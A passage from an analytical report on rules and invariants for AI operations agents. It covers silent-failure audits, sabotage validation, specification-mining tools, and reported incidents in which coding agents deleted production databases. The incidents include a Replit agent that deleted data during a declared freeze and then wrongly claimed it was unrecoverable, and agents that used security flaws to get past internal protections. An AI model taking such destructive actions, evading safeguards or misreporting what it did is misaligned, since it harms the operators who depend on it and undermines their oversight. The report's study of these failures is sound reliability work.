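Wu concludes that such audits stop old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. The last result, 87%, is the same kind of score the bookshop's engineers gave themselves in January, when they tested their new rules on the previous year's outages. A case counts toward the 87% once the new rules block half of its class, so the figure is not the share of repeat incidents that the rules would stop.

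The zero is partly due to how Wu chose the incidents. Wu included an incident only if the system had been failing while every automatic indicator stayed green, which excluded any fault that an invariant flagged at once. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, but it applies almost as strongly to the invariants. The invariants could still have scored above zero, since a daily check might catch a fault that had gone undetected for some hours.

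Fifteen is also a small number. If the rules catch a share p of such incidents, and the incidents are independent, the chance that they catch none of 15 is (1 − p)¹⁵. The largest p compatible with the result, as a one-sided 95% bound, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

If the two partial warnings count as catches, the same method gives a bound of about 36%. Incidents that share a cause provide less information than independent ones, so any shared causes would raise both bounds. Both bounds apply only to silent failures in the system studied.

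The audit also did not test all 90 invariants. The set reached that size in June, after two months in which each postmortem had to add new rules, so it was smaller when the April incidents occurred.

Wu and Claude wrote the rules, classified the incidents and judged what the rules would have caught, without an independent coder. Claude also drafted the paper, under Wu's supervision. Anyone can check the counts of rules and tests in the public repository, but whether an incident lay in an unconsidered dimension depends on how finely one divides dimensions, just as the Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely one divides kinds. A bias towards their own work would probably inflate the 87%. The zero reflects poorly on the hundreds of checks they had written, but it also makes the paper more striking.

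The 12 out of 15 is the most useful of these numbers, but it is not the share of unstated expectations. The register, a settings file, already listed the job that never ran, but no check compared the register with the schedule. That expectation was uncoded rather than unstated, and the 12 may well include others like it.

Failures also continued after the number of rules grew. Wu counted at least 28 occasions on which an error signal existed but never reached a person in usable form. They occurred at a roughly constant rate, each time in a new way. The owner caught roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow.

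How broadly engineers applied the lesson from a failure affected whether it returned. After they repaired one script that used a library without loading it, an automated tool put the same mistake into eight scripts two days later. When they added a scan of the whole repository for a failure, it had not returned by the end of the study, though some scans had been in place for only a few weeks.

### Breaking the system to test its rules

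For months, 67 checks across 21 of Wu's invariants tested nothing. The checking program read each check's code from one named field in a configuration file, but the code for these checks was in a field with a different name. The program found the expected field empty, ran empty code, and recorded a pass because no error occurred. The fault affected 8% of the checks and 23% of the invariants, based on the June totals.

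An earlier bug had hidden dead checks in another way. The daily summary counted checks that reported a failure but ignored checks that crashed, so it showed all invariants as holding when some checks had never finished. The diagnostic tools had the same weakness. During the longest incident, in which backups failed for 60 days, macOS was blocking both the backup job and the tools Wu used to investigate it. The tools returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded this as normal.

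Wu discovered the 67 empty checks through sabotage validation, in which whoever adds a rule must deliberately violate it, confirm that the check fails, and then undo the violation. One new invariant kept passing while its violation was in place, and investigating why led to the misnamed field. The practice also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

This takes little effort and would have prevented the bookshop's March outage. An engineer who asked the server for a single copy of the checkout would have received it and noticed that the binding was missing. Soni similarly broke a model of a system. Wu breaks the actual repository, which also tests whether the checking program is reading the right file.

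However, sabotage tests only the violations that its author imagines. Suppose Microsoft's engineers had tested the safety check in West US by closing one path and then asking to close the other. The check would have correctly refused, giving them good reason to trust it. Only a request to close both paths at once would have exposed the fault. Wu also ran 16 destructive scenarios, ten that replayed old incidents and six that probed suspected blind spots. The system passed all 16 only after Wu added rules in response to the six.

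Some of the protective mechanisms caused incidents themselves. One program compared the job register with the schedule during every audit and corrected any difference. Because the two recorded a name differently, the program added a duplicate entry, which came back three times before Wu barred audits from changing anything. Wu now also prefers to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one.

### Losses that agents caused

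Most of Wu's incidents were hard-to-notice faults in the software around the agent. The best-known losses involving agents are obvious when they happen, and each results from a single destructive command.

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system). It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database in nine seconds. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything.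 Aquino (2026) interviewed Crane and reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

The agent had prose instructions never to guess, and never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. A program that enforced the git rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion, because git is the tool that stores versions of code, and deleting a volume is a web request to Railway.

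Railway also had a rule in software, but did not enforce it on the API, the route that programs use. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a volume deleted through the web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

The two accounts differ on whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to one task or environment, while Abdelwahab lists narrower types and concedes that the sign-up steps did not make the choice clear. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the rest of the data.

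A similar loss had happened nine months earlier at Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs software for its users. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies after Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, had declared a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, which suggests that the freeze existed only in words and was therefore an uncoded expectation. Replit also separated development databases from live ones, and its documentation now describes an agent that works on the development database and, for most applications, reads live data through a read-only copy.

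The third case comes from a far larger operator, AWS, where the tool customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that engineers had let the Kiro assistant make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. Its statement blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand, and notes that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions.

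Who is right hardly matters for judging rules. Kiro normally asks before it acts, and engineers normally need a second person's approval for such a change. This time the engineer had broader permissions than expected, Kiro used those permissions, and nobody required the second approval. The access check ran and passed, but it was faulty because the role behind it was too broad. The approval rule was a custom until Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

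Later cases look similar but are less well documented. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, Landymore (2026) described in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. In both cases there was an obvious rule to state, but it is unclear whether anyone had stated it.

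Press coverage has focused on the agents' confessions. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, and Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. These confessions are weak evidence about causes, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. Replit's agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he then restored it. The PocketOS list is more useful as evidence of what the rules were, since Crane confirms that it is consistent with the company's own settings and Cursor's published instructions.

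A short condition on access would have prevented each of the three losses. The conditions and drawbacks in this table are judgements based on the accounts above.

| Loss | Condition a program could have enforced | Legitimate work refused |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent's database login cannot write to live data | Repairs to live data by the agent |
| PocketOS | A token created for staging or web addresses cannot act on production volumes | None that the company had planned |
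| AWS and Kiro | No change to production without a second person's approval | Urgent repairs while a second person is unavailable |

Rules like these don't require a list of hazards. Whoever writes them only has to decide what the agent's job is and withhold permission for everything else, which is much easier than foreseeing how a cache restart might overload a database. But the first two rules work because those agents' jobs didn't require changing the live system, whereas an operations agent's job does. If its role includes replacing broken environments, a permission check cannot distinguish the replacement that repairs a service from the one that takes it down for 13 hours.

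### Collections of agent incidents

Individual cases cannot show how common such losses are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) offers what seems to be the most relevant count, 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a security vendor.

The researchers started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), safety research, the security press and community threads. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases, including the 188. They do not report how often the model and the reviewers disagreed, or how many relevant records the prompts discarded.

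Halamish and Tokarev's category counts do not match their total. They list 59 incidents of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 exposures of data and 137 cases of real-world damage, which add up to 218. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but they do not mention this. The collection also mixes very different events, including stalled robotaxis, a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital, and individual users' complaints about coding tools. Its account of PocketOS repeats the claim that some data was permanently lost, which Railway contradicts.

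The collection is still useful as a lead. Its largest subgroup consists of 65 incidents in which databases, files, code or cloud resources were deleted, and Halamish and Tokarev attribute most of them to coding agents that had no confirmation step. If that is right, a familiar rule, such as requiring confirmation before a deletion, would have applied to a large part of the collection. They also found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which could reflect wider use of agents, more reporting or both. Nobody knows how many agents were in use, so the counts do not give an incident rate.

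Other collections are more careful to separate incidents that caused harm from those that did not. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records and marks whether each involved a loss or only a researcher's demonstration of a weakness. It classes Replit as a loss. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, of which only 72 caused harm in the wild. The most common root cause, with 82 incidents, is instructions from an untrusted source, such as text that an attacker has planted in a web page. Another 27, or 14%, fall under "unchecked authority", where an agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would have required. PocketOS and Kiro fit that category well. It is much rarer here than Cyera's count would suggest, partly because this catalogue includes so many attacks.

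*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects 547 confirmed safety failures from public bug reports about coding agents. The most consequential ones arose during ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. They happened because agents misread instructions, didn't know enough about their surroundings, or put appearing to succeed ahead of doing the work correctly.

### Whether agents break known rules more often

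All three well-documented losses involved breaking a rule that someone had stated. So did five of the six cloud outages from June 2025 to September 2026, if Google's practice on feature flags was written down. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, because a single exception placed at random among the nine incidents would fall among the six outages two times in three.

The violations do differ in kind. At Microsoft and AWS, the broken rules concerned redundant paths, the order of updates and the age of a plan, and the engineers' checks were slightly too weak. The agents did things that any new employee would know to avoid, such as deleting a live database. People make these mistakes too. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which measures how far coding agents overstep vague instructions, cites engineers' own accounts of deleting the wrong storage bucket and the wrong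 part of a production cluster.

Part of the difference comes from where the incidents happened. PocketOS is a small business and Lemkin was trying out a product, while the six outages happened at firms with large reliability teams. Kiro is the only one of the three agents that worked inside such a firm. Its case involved a misconfigured access check, which is closer to the ordinary pattern.

Publicity has an even stronger influence. The loss of a database in nine seconds during a declared freeze makes an excellent story because the rule was obvious. If an agent starts 36 copies of a program and overloads a catalogue, the postmortem will probably describe a capacity problem, and nobody will add it to a list of agent incidents. Collections of agent failures therefore overstate the share that broke a known rule, and they also omit the actions that rules prevented. Reporters can also attribute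 too much to agents. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) traced some of November's outages to hurried patches for security flaws that AI had found, so AI contributed to those outages, but no agent caused them.

Wu's study suggests the opposite, since 12 of its 15 incidents were in dimensions that no rule covered. How the incidents were selected largely explains each result, because Wu included only failures that no check had detected, and the press mainly reports conspicuous ones. None of these collections allows a fair comparison, which would require recording every change that agents and people made under the same rules at one company and classifying the outages that followed each change.

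Agent-caused losses so far have probably broken known rules more often than ordinary outages have, because companies gave agents permissions that they had previously given only to people who knew the rules. The share of agent-caused losses that break known rules should fall. Replit, Railway and Amazon each closed the gap that allowed the incident soon afterward, and as more gaps close, incidents for which nobody had a rule will make up a larger proportion of those that remain.

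### Agents on call

Engineers take turns being on call, so an alarm can wake them to deal with an outage. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should take over this first response. Companies set their alarms to ignore weak signals because engineers' attention is scarce. An agent has more capacity to investigate, so it could look into every small rise in errors or slight delay before it becomes an outage. It would fix what it could and page a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane sells a product of this kind.

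Tane suggests a cautious first step. A team gives an agent read access to its monitoring data, points it at the noisiest alarm, and spends two weeks counting how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent missed. This tests diagnosis and does little harm if the agent is wrong, but it doesn't show what happens once the agent starts making repairs.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds to Tane. Hochstein expects on-call agents to succeed in many cases, but they will need permission to act without a person. Tane assumes the agents will page someone when they eventually meet an incident too complex for them. Hochstein fears they will instead attempt a repair that makes matters worse, and that people will get involved only after several failures. Engineers would then face the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and perhaps agents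 that are still trying to fix it.

This applies Hochstein's earlier conjecture about interventions and safeguards to a new safeguard. Better models do not reassure him, because he expects their behaviour to become more complex and no easier to predict. As an example, he cites an OpenAI talk about agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and finish their work. A colleague who did that would seem unreasonable to everyone, and engineers rely on colleagues being reasonable when they try to work out what happened during an outage.

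Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can recognise the limits of its competence. Tane's plan requires that it can, since an agent that mistakes a new problem for a familiar one will not page anyone. He partly addresses this by having most investigations end in a proposed code change that a person accepts or rejects, which would make Hochstein's scenario unlikely. But his design also allows automatic fixes, and a service that is down at three in the morning usually needs a restart or a traffic change before anyone has read a proposal.

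The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as first responder when the company's software builds and tests fail. When a colleague reported one evening that about 44 tests were not running, Claude traced the problem to a feature flag that somebody had turned on that morning. Such failures inconvenience engineers, but customers rarely notice them. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk on incidents at Anthropic, says that models are superhuman at reading logs but still confuse correlation with causation when they look for a root cause. An agent with that weakness will sometimes repair the wrong thing even when it has good evidence.

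*SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests repairs directly by injecting faults into a system over a long period while agents try to keep it healthy. In every long run, the agents repaired almost nothing, though they were often looking in the right place. One method, ReAct, took 46 actions, 44 of them aimed at faults that were never repaired. For two other methods, nearly half of the actions hit no live fault. The models tested included Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the repair rate is probably out of date. Hochstein describes the same pattern of continued action without effect. Abdelwahab reports that agents used by Railway's customers similarly tend to keep going after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help.

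Ordinary invariants offer little protection against this. Each restart, each added copy and each change of route can satisfy every rule, as the bookshop's agent showed in September and December. A rule on sequences would do more, for example:

> failed repairs in one incident ≤ 2, then stop and page an engineer

Writing this rule doesn't require foreseeing the fault. Suppose each failed repair has an independent 5% chance of making the outage worse. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, with 20 attempts and just under 10% with two. The rule prolongs the outage when the third attempt would have worked and the engineer takes half an hour to start work. It also needs a program other than the agent to decide that a repair has failed, and in Wu's system the automatic indicators stayed green through failures that lasted for weeks.

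## Rules derived automatically from code, tests and past failures

Hand-written rules cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. Specification mining tries to avoid this limit by deriving rules automatically from a system's code, tests, configuration, logs or past failures. If it worked well enough, no engineer would need to foresee that 36 new storefront copies could overwhelm a catalogue program.

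### Relations that no run contradicts

The best-known early tool is Daikon, which Michael Ernst and three colleagues introduced in 1999. It works in four steps:

1. Run the program, usually by running its tests, and record the values of its variables.
2. Fill in templates such as x = c or x < y with every combination of the recorded variables.
3. Discard each candidate that any run contradicts.
4. Report the rest as likely invariants.

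Suppose the bookshop mines rules from three days of its own records.

| Day | Storefront copies (s) | Database connections (d) | Cache machines (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 40 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 60 | 3 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 50 | 3 |

With the templates x = c, x < y and x = 10y, Monday's figures support seven candidate rules. Tuesday's contradict s = 4 and d = 40, which leaves k = 3, k < s, s < d, k < d and d = 10s. Wednesday's contradict none of these. The rule d = 10s is true by design, because each copy opens ten connections, but k = 3 is true only because the shop happened to have three cache machines that week. A checker that enforced both rules would correctly flag a copy that opened 50 connections, but it would also wrongly reject a fourth cache machine.

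More data removes candidate rules that hold only by coincidence. If a false candidate holds in each independent run with probability q, it survives n runs with probability qⁿ. Of 10,000 false candidates with q = 0.9, about 52 survive 50 runs and probably none survives 100. But if the shop never changes its number of cache machines, the rule k = 3 holds in every run, so q is 1 and no amount of data will remove it.

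Mining can sometimes find a requirement that nobody had stated. Before December, the bookshop had never started more than five storefront copies at once. A miner with a template for upper limits would have reported "at most five copies start at once", and a checker enforcing that rule would have blocked the change that brought down the catalogue. However, the same miner would report a limit for every program the shop runs, including those that can safely start fifty copies. The shop cannot tell from its records which limits matter, because it had never exceeded any of them.

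In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures in Production*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of mining on ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and HBase. They adapted Dinv, which extends Daikon's approach to distributed programs, and obtained 116,852 rules. These caught 3 of the 20 real silent failures that the researchers reproduced. Many of the rules held only by coincidence. One required a sampling rate to equal 0.1, its value in the tests, and another required the size of a cache to differ from an unrelated timing value. Recording all the variables also cut the systems' throughput by more than half on average.

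### Rules from repaired bugs

Oathkeeper, which Lou and colleagues built after their study of 109 silent failures, derives rules from bugs that developers have fixed. For each bug, it runs the test that developers added with the fix, first on the repaired program and then on the buggy one, and records events such as function calls and state changes. It fits 18 templates to the recording of the repaired program and keeps the resulting rules that the buggy program broke.

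One template is p ⇒ q, meaning that a q follows every p. Suppose C stands for a client's session closing, D for ZooKeeper deleting that session's temporary record, and S for ZooKeeper saving a snapshot of its data. The test produces these two sequences:

> repaired program: C D S C D
>
> buggy program: C D S C

Three rules fit the first sequence: C ⇒ D, S ⇒ C and S ⇒ D. In the second sequence, no deletion follows the last closing or the snapshot, so C ⇒ D and S ⇒ D fail. S ⇒ C still holds, so Oathkeeper drops it as unaffected by the bug. It keeps the other two, of which C ⇒ D is a true rule and S ⇒ D is accidental.

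To remove such accidental rules, Oathkeeper checks the remaining rules against the system's whole test suite and drops any that a correct run breaks. A test that saved a snapshot and deleted nothing afterwards would eliminate S ⇒ D. Without such a test, the rule goes into production.

The comparison is still a large improvement on Daikon, because a bug is evidence of which rules matter. The bookshop's k = 3 would have held in both versions of a program, so Oathkeeper would have discarded it.

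Oathkeeper derived 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in ZooKeeper, HDFS and Kafka. Lou and colleagues reproduced seven newer failures, introduced 9 to 34 months after the old ones, and the rules caught six of them. Checking the rules reduced throughput by 1.27% on average. In one of the six, ZooKeeper created a temporary record for a session that was expiring, and the record remained after the session ended. The rule that caught this came from a failure that users had reported nine months earlier and that had a different cause. Oathkeeper missed a failure in which ZooKeeper sent a client the wrong kind of notification. One of its templates could have expressed the violated guarantee, but the old test wasn't good enough for Oathkeeper to infer the right rule.

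The score of six out of seven overstates how well Oathkeeper works in general, because Lou and colleagues chose newer failures that broke promises related to those in the old cases. The 2025 study, whose authors include all three of Oathkeeper's developers, tested it on 20 failures that the researchers had not matched to old ones, and it caught five. It caught five of the 11 failures in ZooKeeper and HDFS, but none of the nine in Cassandra and HBase, which the researchers had to adapt it to. Mined rules of this type therefore seem to work well against new ways of breaking a promise that has been broken before, and much less well against other failures.

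### Turning tests into production checks

Lou, Parikesit and colleagues built T2C to use ordinary tests as well as tests written after a bug. One ZooKeeper test creates a temporary record named /stest, ends the session, waits, and asserts that the record is gone. This test can't be used unchanged to monitor a live system, because real clients choose other names for their records.

T2C finds the assertion and works backwards through the test to collect the lines it depends on. It replaces /stest with a variable, then runs the test to learn which operations have to come first. The result is a general check:

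> if a client created temporary record x and its session has closed, x does not exist

T2C tries to leave out operations that change the system, such as deletions, so that the checks only observe. It also discards a check that fails on the test it came from or raises an alarm while other tests pass.

In the four systems, T2C derived 672 working checkers from 2,172 suitable tests. They caught 15 of the 20 failures, typically within a fifth of a second. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 51% to 91%. Developers had written the relevant tests an average of 3.9 years before the failures, but nothing applied the knowledge in them to the running systems.

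T2C missed the other five failures because the existing tests didn't cover the violated guarantee, lacked useful assertions, or were too convoluted to generalise. When the researchers wrote a short test for one of the five, T2C turned it into a checker that caught the failure. This shows that T2C can use a good test, but the researchers already knew what to test for.

T2C also found a violation that nobody had reported. While the researchers were injecting faults into ZooKeeper 3.9.2, then the latest release, a checker raised an alarm because some temporary records never expired on certain servers. This broke a long-standing ZooKeeper guarantee about temporary records, and ZooKeeper's developers classed the bug as critical.

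*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the same task, partly because T2C handles fixed numbers in tests poorly. For example, one ZooKeeper test adds a child to a record, removes it, and checks that the record has zero children. T2C's checker would require zero children every time. FlyCatcher's checker keeps its own list of the children that clients add and remove, and compares it with ZooKeeper's list. The model receives the tests but not the code of the functions they test, so it cannot copy a bug from that code into the rule.

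FlyCatcher runs each draft checker on existing tests and returns any errors to the model for correction. From 400 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 334 checkers that passed this stage, and 300 of them also passed the systems' full test suites. T2C produced 88 from the same tests. Without the corrections, only 48 of the model's checkers passed. A checker cost about $0.60 on average, and running the checkers slowed the tests by 2.7% to 40.3%, depending on the system.

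To test the checkers, Souza and colleagues planted 3,366 small faults in ZooKeeper's code. The tests caught 1,544, and FlyCatcher's checkers caught 26 (1.4%) of the remaining 1,822. That percentage understates the checkers' usefulness. Of 30 missed faults that the researchers examined, 18 did not change the program's behaviour and 12 were in situations that the tests never produced. T2C caught five of the 26, but Souza and colleagues ran it only on those 26, so it might also catch faults that FlyCatcher missed. They did not test FlyCatcher on failures from real use, so its results cannot be compared with T2C's 15 out of 20.

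### Three ways of counting false alarms

A false alarm occurs when a rule reports a violation although the system is behaving correctly. The three tools' published false-alarm rates measure different things, so the large apparent improvement from one tool to the next may be misleading.

| Tool | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oathkeeper | Rules that raised a false alarm, out of all rules that came into play | 4% in ZooKeeper, 9% in HDFS, 12% in Kafka |
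| T2C | False alarms, out of all the times a check ran | 0.6% in HBase to 3.2% in HDFS |
| FlyCatcher | Failed calls, out of all calls to a checker | 0.003% in ZooKeeper, none in Cassandra |

Oathkeeper's false-alarm rate is the share of rules that raise false alarms, while T2C's is the share of runs that do. Suppose 100 rules each run 1,000 times, and two of them are wrong and raise 50 false alarms each. Oathkeeper's method gives a rate of 2% and T2C's gives 0.1%. FlyCatcher's rate is even lower, partly because its checkers run after every change to the data they watch. They ran 5.5 million times in the ZooKeeper trial and failed 169 times.

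The raw counts are more informative. T2C's 1.3% rate in ZooKeeper came from 403 false alarms in half an hour, or one every four and a half seconds. Nearly all came from two tests, so an engineer could have silenced them after a short trial. Oathkeeper's percentages correspond to roughly one wrong rule in ZooKeeper, nine in Kafka and 72 in HDFS. A team could easily review one bad rule, but it might well switch the tool off if it had to track down 72.

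T2C and FlyCatcher measured their false alarms while a program disrupted the network every ten seconds, which is harsher than normal use. But a checkpoint in front of an operations agent refuses requests instead of raising alarms, and a false refusal can prolong an outage. False refusals are also most likely during an outage, because repairs often put a system into states that did not occur while the miner was collecting data. None of these experiments measured how many useful repairs the mined rules would have blocked.

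### Rules for infrastructure code

The tools above check whether software does what it is supposed to do. Rules about cloud resources are closer to what engineers write for operations agents. Many companies describe these resources in Terraform, a language in which engineers list the machines, networks and databases they want and a program creates them. Terraform catches spelling mistakes and similar errors, but a file can pass its checks and still describe something the cloud provider will not create.

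Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, built Zodiac to find the missing rules for Microsoft Azure. They collected about 6,000 usable projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, with 3.8 million lines of Terraform. Zodiac filled in 84 templates from these projects and scored each candidate rule X ⇒ Y in two ways:

> confidence = P(Y | X)
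>
> lift = P(Y | X) ÷ P(Y)

Confidence is the share of cases with X that also have Y. Lift corrects for properties that nearly everything has. If 99% of machines with a certain disk are in Europe, confidence is high, but if 99% of all machines are in Europe, lift is 1 and the disk is irrelevant to location. When the projects had too few examples to determine a number, such as how many network cards a type of machine can have, Zodiac used GPT-4 to look it up in the provider's documents.

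Mining produced about 9,800 candidates, and the two scores eliminated about 5,600. Zodiac then tested the rest on Azure. For each candidate, it took a small program that obeyed the rule, changed it as little as possible to break that rule and preferably no other, and tried to deploy both versions. Zodiac kept the rule if the first version deployed and the second failed. This left 539 rules.

One of Zodiac's rules requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. Another requires a machine's system disk and data disk to have different names, which surprises users because Terraform treats the two disks as different things. Terraform's own validation command found a genuine violation in only about 4% of roughly 500 programs that broke Zodiac's rules.

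Of the 539 rules, 29 (5.4%) were false. Additional projects exposed 17 of them by deploying successfully despite breaking a rule, and the researchers found the other 12 by comparing the rules with the documentation. One false rule required a virtual machine on a network to name a source image, the template from which Azure builds its disk. An image is necessary if the user creates the disk from one, but not if the user attaches an existing disk. Hardly any of the collected projects attached an existing disk, so Zodiac derived a rule that always required an image. Its deployment test did not expose the error, because a program that omits the source image without attaching an existing disk does fail.

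Using the remaining 510 rules, Zodiac found violations in 85 projects, about 2% of those it checked. A GitHub search for violations of just three of the rules turned up over 200 more projects. Some of these may be unfinished projects that nobody deployed. Four official usage examples for Azure's Terraform plugin also broke the rules, and the plugin's developers corrected them. One example gave an application gateway a Basic internet address where Azure requires a Standard one. Changing only that setting would have broken a second rule, because Standard addresses cannot use the example's dynamic allocation.

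The deployment test restricts Zodiac to rules that the cloud already enforces in some way. Breaking one of these rules usually leaves a deployment failed or half-finished. Repairing it may require rebuilding a whole network and everything in it, but Azure would have stopped most of these requests anyway. The rules that matter most for an operations agent concern changes that Azure accepts. For example, Azure will deploy a database open to the internet, or a checkout program with only one copy, without an error. If Zodiac had mined the rule "the customer database must be private", its test would have deployed a public database successfully and discarded the rule as false.

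People still write most rules of that second kind. *ControlsDSL*, a paper by engineers at Amazon Web Services and a colleague, describes the controls that cloud providers use to check customers' encryption and network isolation. These controls are typically written in Python or Java, which makes them hard to analyse, test exhaustively and maintain. The paper proposes a restricted language for them, so that a solver can generate test inputs and prove that two versions of a control are equivalent. This should reduce the number of faulty checks, but a person still has to decide what each control requires.

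### Rules that a network's configuration already satisfies

Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Config2Spec*, mined rules from the configuration files of routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network. Config2Spec takes these files and a number k, and returns every policy that holds whichever k or fewer links fail. It looks for four kinds of policy:

- Traffic from a router can reach a destination.
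- Traffic from a router cannot reach a destination.
- Traffic passes through a particular router on the way.
- Traffic splits over at least two paths.

Like Daikon, Config2Spec starts with all possible candidates and discards those that a case contradicts. It simulates the network with particular links down and drops every candidate policy that fails. Simulating every combination of failures would take too long on a large network, so it passes the remaining policies to a verifier, which either proves that a policy holds in all the combinations or finds one in which it fails. No policy is therefore kept just because the simulations missed a combination that violates it. For networks of more than 150 routers, Config2Spec took up to 2.7 hours with one common routing protocol and up to 13.7 hours with another.

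Birkner and colleagues give an example network with five routers and seven links, of which at most one may fail. A filter on the link from router 5 to router 2 drops traffic bound for a network called p1. Config2Spec checks eight situations (no failure, or one of seven) and finds ten policies, but "router 5 cannot reach p1" is not among them, because if the filtered link fails, traffic reaches p1 by another route. An operator who wrote the filter to keep router 5 away from p1 would learn from the missing policy that the filter is not enough. Mined rules are a good way to check hand-written ones in this way, because the operator can compare what they intended with what the configuration does.

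Enforcing the mined policies automatically is riskier. One of the ten is that router 4 splits its traffic to a second network over two paths. The operators may have planned this, or it may be a side effect of how they weighted the links, and the configuration is the same either way. One operator told Birkner and colleagues that quick fixes for congestion or broken hardware often stay in place long after the engineer responsible has left. Config2Spec would report the effects of such a fix as policy. An operations agent required to follow that policy could not remove the fix, even if removing it was the right repair.

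*Network Specification Mining With High Fidelity, Scalability, and Readability* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents NetMiner, a successor to Config2Spec that mines specifications more faithful to real networks. Config2Spec considers failures of logical links, but several logical links may share one cable. In one of the paper's examples, a subnet (a block of addresses) appears to have two routes and to tolerate one failure, but both routes depend on the same physical connection, so a single failure cuts it off. NetMiner simulates failures of the physical links instead, and avoids much of the extra work by skipping failures that cannot affect a given policy.

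NetMiner's results show how unwieldy a complete rule set can be. In one real data centre with 230 subnets, it found 51,631 rules of the form "subnet A can reach subnet B", compared with about 20,000 lines of configuration. The 230 subnets form 230 × 229 = 52,670 ordered pairs, so the rules cover about 98% of them. Enforcing every rule would stop an agent from isolating a subnet that an attacker had entered.

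Kang and colleagues therefore compress the rules for human readers. If three sources can each reach two destinations, except for one pair, NetMiner reports one summary and one exception instead of five separate rules. This shortens the list by a factor of ten to a hundred. The exceptions are probably the most useful part, since each is either a mistake or a deliberate restriction that should have its own rule. However, NetMiner has little support for rules about traffic volume, and several of the cloud outages began with an overloaded system.

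### Deciding which habits are requirements

The more successful tools all used some evidence beyond the records of normal running. Oathkeeper used a known bug, T2C and FlyCatcher used developers' assertions, and Zodiac used Azure's rejections. A company that wants to mine rules for an operations agent has to find similar evidence to judge its own habits, and the available sources are less convenient.

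A rehearsal system is the closest equivalent to Zodiac's test. To find out whether "at most five copies start at once" is a requirement, the bookshop could start six copies there, then 12, then 40, and see what breaks. The result would be reliable only if the rehearsal catalogue had the same capacity as the live one and handled as many requests. Small companies rarely pay for a full duplicate of their systems.

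An engineer could review the candidates instead. At ten seconds each, the data centre's 51,631 rules would take 143 hours. If they were compressed a hundredfold, about 516 would remain, and reviewing those at a minute each would take less than nine hours. That is manageable, but when a rule reflects an unstated expectation, the reviewer often lacks the knowledge that mining was supposed to replace. The engineer would know which subnets should communicate, for example, but might not know how many copies the catalogue program can supply.

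Past outages could be used to judge candidate rules, as Oathkeeper uses past bugs, but only after the first outage of each kind has happened. A live outage is also harder to learn from than a bug, because the hour before it differs from an ordinary hour in many ways, whereas Oathkeeper runs the same test on two versions that differ by a single fix.

The published success rates probably overstate what a company could expect from mining rules for its own operations. The failures come from widely used open-source programs, three of which have more than 3,000 tests each, whereas few companies write tests for how they have connected and sized their own services. Somebody had also noticed each of T2C's 20 failures and described it well enough for the researchers to reproduce, and they had to drop four others. The experiments covered software bugs and configuration errors, but not live commands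 of the sort an operations agent gives, such as restarting a cache or moving traffic.

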